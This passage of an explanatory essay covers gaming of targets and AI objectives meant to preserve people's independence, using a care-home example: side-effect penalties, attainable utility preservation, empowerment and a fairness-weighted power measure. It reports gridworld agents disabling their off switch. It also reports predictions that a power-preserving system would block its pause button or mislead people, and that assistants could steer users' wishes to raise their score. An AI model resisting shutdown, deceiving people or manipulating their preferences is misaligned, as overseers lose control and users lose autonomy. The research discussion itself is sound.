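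The benefit may not appear everywhere. Australia introduced similar four-hour rules, and a study of 16 hospitals found less overcrowding but was inconclusive on deaths within 30 days, according to Open Forum. Still, Bevan (2009), who had helped to document the gaming, concluded in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that they had not. Black (2022) argued that *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, and for that reason opposed plans to abolish the four-hour target.

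The eye patients were not in the emergency department, so Gruber and colleagues' result doesn't undo the harm to them. Together, the two findings suggest that a target can do a lot of good even when people game it, provided that what it counts matters in itself. A shorter wait may save a life even if the manager shortened it only to keep her job. A resident who gets a walk because the home needs to record one has still had a walk, whereas a home that pursues a satisfaction score may do nothing for its residents.

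So the sceptics are right about some indicators but not all, and they overlook protections that don't rely on indicators. For example, if the residents' committee sets the breakfast hours, the operator has no figure to manipulate, though it may still pressure the committee.

### The case for a single objective

A different objection is that an organisation with several goals has no clear goal. Jensen (2010), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argues that it is logically impossible to maximise in more than one dimension. He thinks companies should maximise their total market value, and that this serves society best as long as there are no monopolies or externalities (costs or benefits that fall on outsiders). He doesn't want companies to ignore customers and employees, since a company that treats them badly won't be worth much in the long run.

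Jensen's logical point is correct, but it still allows an evaluation to protect independence. Software that maximises 3x while keeping I at 5 or more has one objective and one limit. A weighted sum also gives the software a single number to maximise. Jensen's argument does rule out telling the software, or a manager, to do as well as possible on everything without saying how to trade one goal off against another.

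His economic case fits the residence poorly. If a man loses the ability to walk, the harm falls on him rather than on the operator. He can't easily switch to another home either, because moving at 84 is hard and the council pays for most of the places. Families might avoid homes where residents lose their independence, which would reduce an operator's value, but only if they could find out which homes those were.

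Jensen's concern about accountability is stronger. A manager with several goals can excuse almost any result. If falls go up, she can say that residents are walking more, and if residents stop walking, she can say that fewer are falling. The council can prevent this by agreeing on the trade-off beforehand, as the Melbourne hospitals did when they decided how many extra falls they would accept in return for fewer bed alarms. Residents should have a say in how many falls the council accepts, since they are the ones who would be walking and falling.

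## Can an AI system be built to preserve people's independence?

Weights and floors protect only the goods that someone has named. Some researchers have therefore tried to design AI systems that keep people's options open without having to list those options.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 2 concerns a system that changes only the goods in its score and keeps every other good exactly where it started. They prove that if a designer could build such a system, each gain in its score would be an equal gain in true value, as long as the score values the listed goods as people do. This is because nothing outside the score would have changed.

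In the residence, the software would have to keep independence at 7.2 while it raised the council's three figures. But the residence already uses all its resources when x is 4, so the software couldn't raise them, and the true value would stay at 19.2. That is better than the 17.3 that residents otherwise end up with, but worse than the 20 they could reach by giving up some independence. The rule blocks any trade that reduces independence, even one that would benefit residents overall, so it allows gains only where there are unused resources.

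It is also very hard to follow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the set of goods to hold constant is probably large and unknown. People at the residence might never think to mention the friendships that residents keep up over a long breakfast. The software also can't hold everything constant, because any care plan changes something, and residents grow older whatever the software does. A designer has to decide which changes count and what to compare them with.

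### Penalties for closing off possibilities

Designers could subtract a penalty from the system's score whenever it makes other outcomes harder to reach. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) calculate how easily an AI agent could bring about each possible state of the world, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is the average loss across all states, compared with a baseline. Suppose care software could arrange a resident's day in ten ways, and a change makes three of them permanently impossible. The penalty is 0.3, multiplied by a weight the designer chooses.

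The penalty should be weighted heavily enough that a robot won't break a vase to save a few seconds crossing a room, but lightly enough that it will still break the eggs it needs for an omelette.

Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of a few squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. An agent that compares the world with its starting state may take the sushi off the belt, because eating it can't be undone. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted avoids this problem, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks, then puts it back because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. The researchers preferred a baseline that compares each action with doing nothing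 at that moment, which avoided both problems.

These results are encouraging, but for each gridworld the researchers chose the weight that performed best by the designer's true preferences, an advantage a care home operator wouldn't have. The exact calculation also compares every pair of possible states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds.

Doing nothing can be a poor baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a self-driving car on a winding road. If the car did nothing, it would crash and spill the passengers' coffee anyway, so it is not penalized for spilling coffee while driving. If residents would go without meals whenever the software did nothing, almost any timetable would look harmless by comparison.

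Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of extra goals, generated at random, and calculate how well it could pursue each one after an action and after doing nothing:

score = task reward − λ × (sum of changes in ability ÷ total ability after doing nothing)

Suppose the agent's ability to pursue three random goals is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 if it does nothing, and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9 if it takes a shortcut. The changes add up to 0.5, and the values for doing nothing add up to 2.0, so the fraction is 0.25. With λ at 0.67, the usual setting in the experiments, taking the shortcut reduces a reward of 1 by 0.17.

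Random goals can work because many goals depend on the same things. For instance, breaking an expensive machine interferes with everything a factory might use it to make. In the experiments, as few as five random goals discouraged side effects that the researchers had never described to the agent.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone might encourage an agent to disable its off switch, because an agent that does so can pursue almost any goal better than one that people have shut down.

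Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds, where the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt or block a pallet on its way to someone. The simplest version of the method still disabled the off switch, because it looked only one step ahead and the benefit of staying on came later. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished tasks that required reaching a goal square.

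The method has since worked in a more complicated simulation, where Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*). But *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limits of the original method: designers must work out the best the agent could do on every extra goal, have no principled way to choose λ, and get no guarantee about how often the agent will overstep a safety limit.

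### The AI's options and the residents' options

*Be Considerate* (2021) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own ability to pursue goals rather than people's. Relative reachability has the same limit, since it measures what the agent could bring about.

In the residence, the software can restore the open breakfast at any time by changing the timetable, so both penalties could be small even though no resident can change the timetable back. But the software can't restore lost leg strength. A penalty that covered effects several weeks ahead would count that loss, provided the software's model of the world included residents' leg strength.

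These penalties are therefore better at preventing irreversible damage than at protecting people's say over their lives. They could even discourage a system from giving up power. If the residents' committee regained its right to set mealtimes, the software could no longer arrange every possible daily schedule, and both methods could penalize that loss.

### Measuring a person's options in bits

Other researchers measure what the person can do. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, based on channel capacity, the most information that a sender can get through a communication line. Here the sender is a person, her message is an action, and the receiver sees only the state of the world afterwards. Her empowerment is the largest number of bits that this later state could reveal about her action:

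empowerment = the maximum of [uncertainty about the later state − uncertainty that remains once we know her action]

The maximum is over all the ways she could spread her choices among her actions. If each action always has the same result, knowing the action tells us the result, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach. A resident who can spend the morning in the garden, the kitchen, the lounge or her own room has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If the software closes the garden and the kitchen, she has 1 bit. If carers then misunderstand one request in ten and take her to the other room, she has 0.53 bits.

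The measure doesn't account for whether anyone wants the options. A choice among sixteen puddings scores 4 bits, while a choice between walking and using a wheelchair scores 1. Krakovna and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. This takes away the person's lunch but may leave the number of reachable states unchanged.

It also ignores whether people know about their options. A resident who doesn't know she can refuse the wheelchair might still get full credit for having that choice.

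Empowering one person can also disempower another. Suppose two residents share a television with four channels. Whoever holds the remote control has 2 bits of empowerment and the other has none, so software that empowers only one of them will give him the remote. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner showed with simulated people that helping one person could reduce another's influence.

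### A fairer measure of power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) tries to correct several of these faults. It defines a goal as any set of states that a person might want. For each goal, it estimates the probability that the person would achieve it, reduced slightly for delay. The estimate uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, so an option that a person doesn't know about adds little to their power.

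They then raise each probability to a power greater than 1, usually 2, add the results and take the base-2 logarithm. A man who can reliably achieve any of four outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as before. If a manager refuses half of the man's requests, each probability drops from 1 to 0.5, the squares add up to 1, and he has 0 bits. Squaring makes a few dependable choices worth more than many uncertain ones.

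Heitzig and Potham give each person a disempowerment score of 2 to the power of −ξ times her bits of power, then add up the scores, and the system tries to keep the total low. If ξ is 1, someone with no choice scores 1, someone with 1 bit scores 0.5, and someone with unlimited power scores 0. Suppose two residents have 1 bit each, for a total of 1. If one of them loses her last choice, her score rises to 1, which equals the old total, so no gain to the other resident can make up for the loss.

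This protection weakens as the group grows. With three residents, the total starts at 1.5. If one loses her last choice and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the total drops to 1.25, which the system would treat as an improvement. In a residence of forty where everybody starts with 1 bit, ξ would have to be at least 5.3 to rule this out however much the other 39 gain. Someone has to choose ξ, and that choice determines how far the home may sacrifice one resident's freedom for the rest.

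The measure still doesn't account for which options matter. Heitzig and Potham avoid having the system guess what a particular person wants, because people's goals change and are hard to infer. They acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, as in the pudding example. They suggest, as one remedy, giving more weight to goals that people seem to have, but the system would then have to form beliefs about what people want after all.

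### How such a system would behave

Heitzig and Potham worked out what their objective would lead a system to do in several simple situations. They prove some of the predictions in the table under strong assumptions and only argue for the others.

| Situation | Predicted behaviour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a choice | Gives a moderate number of options | People choose badly from very long menus |
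| Receiving an order | May ask for confirmation, then obeys | The order may be a mistake |
| Making promises | Commits itself to predictable responses | People can plan better |
| Dividing resources between two people | Usually splits them equally | The person with less power counts for more |
| People would cooperate better if they were wrong about each other | May mislead them | They would achieve more of their goals |

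The best menu size depends on how reliably a person chooses. If she is seven times as likely to pick the option she needs as any other single option, the best menu has about six options. If a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, the system would ask her to confirm once. This raises her chance of getting what she wanted from 0.89 to 0.96, with a small reduction for delay included. Asking a second time would lower it slightly.

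The least reassuring predictions are about switching the system off. The system would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would end its help for good. It would also block the pause button if it predicted that people would use the button too often. In one example, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system leaves the pause button working only if it predicts that she will use it less than about one time in eleven. This result comes from an appendix that appears to score power less steeply than the main text does. With the main text's formula and otherwise similar settings, the limit would be closer to one time in a thousand.

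The more people depend on the system, the stronger its reason to stay on. A system that had let people's abilities fade could correctly calculate that pausing it would leave them helpless, and disable the pause button for that reason. People would then have lost both the ability to manage without the system and the power to refuse it.

The measure doesn't protect unaided ability by default, because it counts what people can do with the system's help. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the system plan as if it might break down. Suppose a wheelchair service can take the man of 84 to any of four places while the software is running, but he is stuck in his room when it isn't. With daily walking practice, he could reach three places either way. If ξ and the parameter that controls trade-offs over time are both 1, the system would choose the practice only if it assumed it would be down more than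 one day in nine. A realistic failure rate would probably be too low for the system to choose the practice.

They also mention that a system could use the measure as a limit, following its user's instructions as long as its actions weren't likely to reduce people's overall power in the long run. This would protect only the total across everyone, so one resident could still lose power.

### What researchers have tried

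The 2026 paper contains proofs and toy examples, and leaves practical tests to later work. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version of the objective in a small gridworld. A simulated person stood behind a locked door, and a robot didn't know which square she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

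The robot was never told to open the door, so the experiment shows that the objective can produce useful help. But the experiment involved only one person, and the robot faced no hard choices. Opening the door didn't weaken her or disadvantage anyone else, and she had no reason to switch the robot off. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people and for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

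At least one language-model assistant trained for empowerment has been tested with people. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), by Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues, describes a coding assistant. An assistant that finishes a whole program makes many decisions that the programmer might have made differently, so this one learned to write only code that a language model could easily predict, then stop and let the programmer decide what came next. The idea is that predictable code involves little choice, so writing it saves effort without taking away much control.

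In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a comparison model 78 per cent of the time, although it made fewer suggestions. This suggests that people can like an assistant that leaves decisions to them. The study measured preferences and use rather than what people could do alone, so it doesn't show that they kept their skills. Beginners may need to practise writing the code that is easiest to predict.

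### Can following people's wishes reduce their independence?

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that building a system to do what people ask isn't enough to preserve their independence, even if the system is truthful, forces nobody and doesn't seek power for itself. Such a system would arrange a walk if the man of 84 asked for one.

Mitelut and colleagues start from the fact that people's intentions depend partly on their surroundings, which include the AI. A system rewarded for satisfying intentions can do better by serving people well, or by leading them to want things that are easier to provide. People may not notice the change, because they can feel in control when they aren't. The researchers conclude that such systems will tend to narrow people's choices unless designers make agency, meaning people's control over their own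 goals, a separate part of the objective.

Suppose the residence's software is rewarded for the share of requests it meets. It can meet 60 per cent of requests to walk, because a carer has to be free, and 95 per cent of requests for a wheelchair. If the man asks to walk on 90 per cent of days and for a wheelchair on the rest, it meets 64 per cent of his requests. If he asks to walk on only 30 per cent of days, it meets 85 per cent. The software can therefore raise its score by 21 points without arranging any extra walks, by offering the chair first until he asks to walk less often.

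Small influences could greatly change what people want over time. If each day's offer reduced the man's wish to walk by 1 per cent, his chance of asking to walk on a given day would fall from 90 to 33 per cent after 100 days. Mitelut and colleagues report that in their simulations, AI systems could change people's goals drastically even when other influences were ten to a hundred times stronger than the AI's.

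But that depends on what the other influences do. If they push at random, they may largely cancel out, while a small steady push will add up. If they pull people back towards what they used to want, the steady push may hardly matter. Suppose the man's daughter and his physiotherapist encourage him to walk, and each day restore 10 per cent of whatever his wish to walk has lost. He would then settle at about 82 per cent of days. A resident with no visitors would have much less protection from the same software.

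The argument therefore shows that an AI system that follows people's intentions can reduce their independence, but only if it can influence what they want, its reward depends on their later wishes, and other influences are too weak to reverse the change. The evidence from real assistants is mixed. Claude's users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them, but the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested hardly favoured disempowering replies. Mitelut and colleagues were writing about AI more capable than people, so their conclusions may not apply to present-day assistants.

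People can also want to stay independent. A pupil who asks a chatbot to teach her algebra will keep more of her ability if it teaches her than if it does her homework. Mitelut and colleagues argue that agency is too important to leave implicit, in response to the possible objection that a well-aligned system would respect such wishes without a separate rule. Their argument is reasonable when people ask for quick answers and never mention what they might forget.

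One of their suggested tests for lost agency is less convincing. They propose that an AI could be said to pre-empt someone's agency once it predicts her choices with a certain accuracy, for example more than 30 per cent. Someone guessing at random among three breakfasts would be right 33 per cent of the time, which is already above that threshold. Agency depends on whether a person could have chosen something else, so a carer who knows that a resident always has porridge hasn't taken anything from him if he could have had another breakfast.

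Their remedy also raises the question of who decides how much agency people should keep. Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to take over more and more of this evaluation from people, and think an AI that chose people's goals for them might be safer than one that followed goals they had chosen. But if the software required a man to walk for the sake of his agency when he would rather save his energy for the garden, it would take that decision away from him.

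They also suggest a more modest protection, a fixed limit on how far an AI system may influence people's values. A designer could also reward the software for meeting the wishes residents had when they arrived. This would remove the benefit of changing those wishes, but the software would then ignore anyone who had sincerely changed his mind. Instead, the software could show the man that he used to ask for a walk on nine days out of ten and now asks on three, offer him a walk that morning, and let him decide whether he minds the change.
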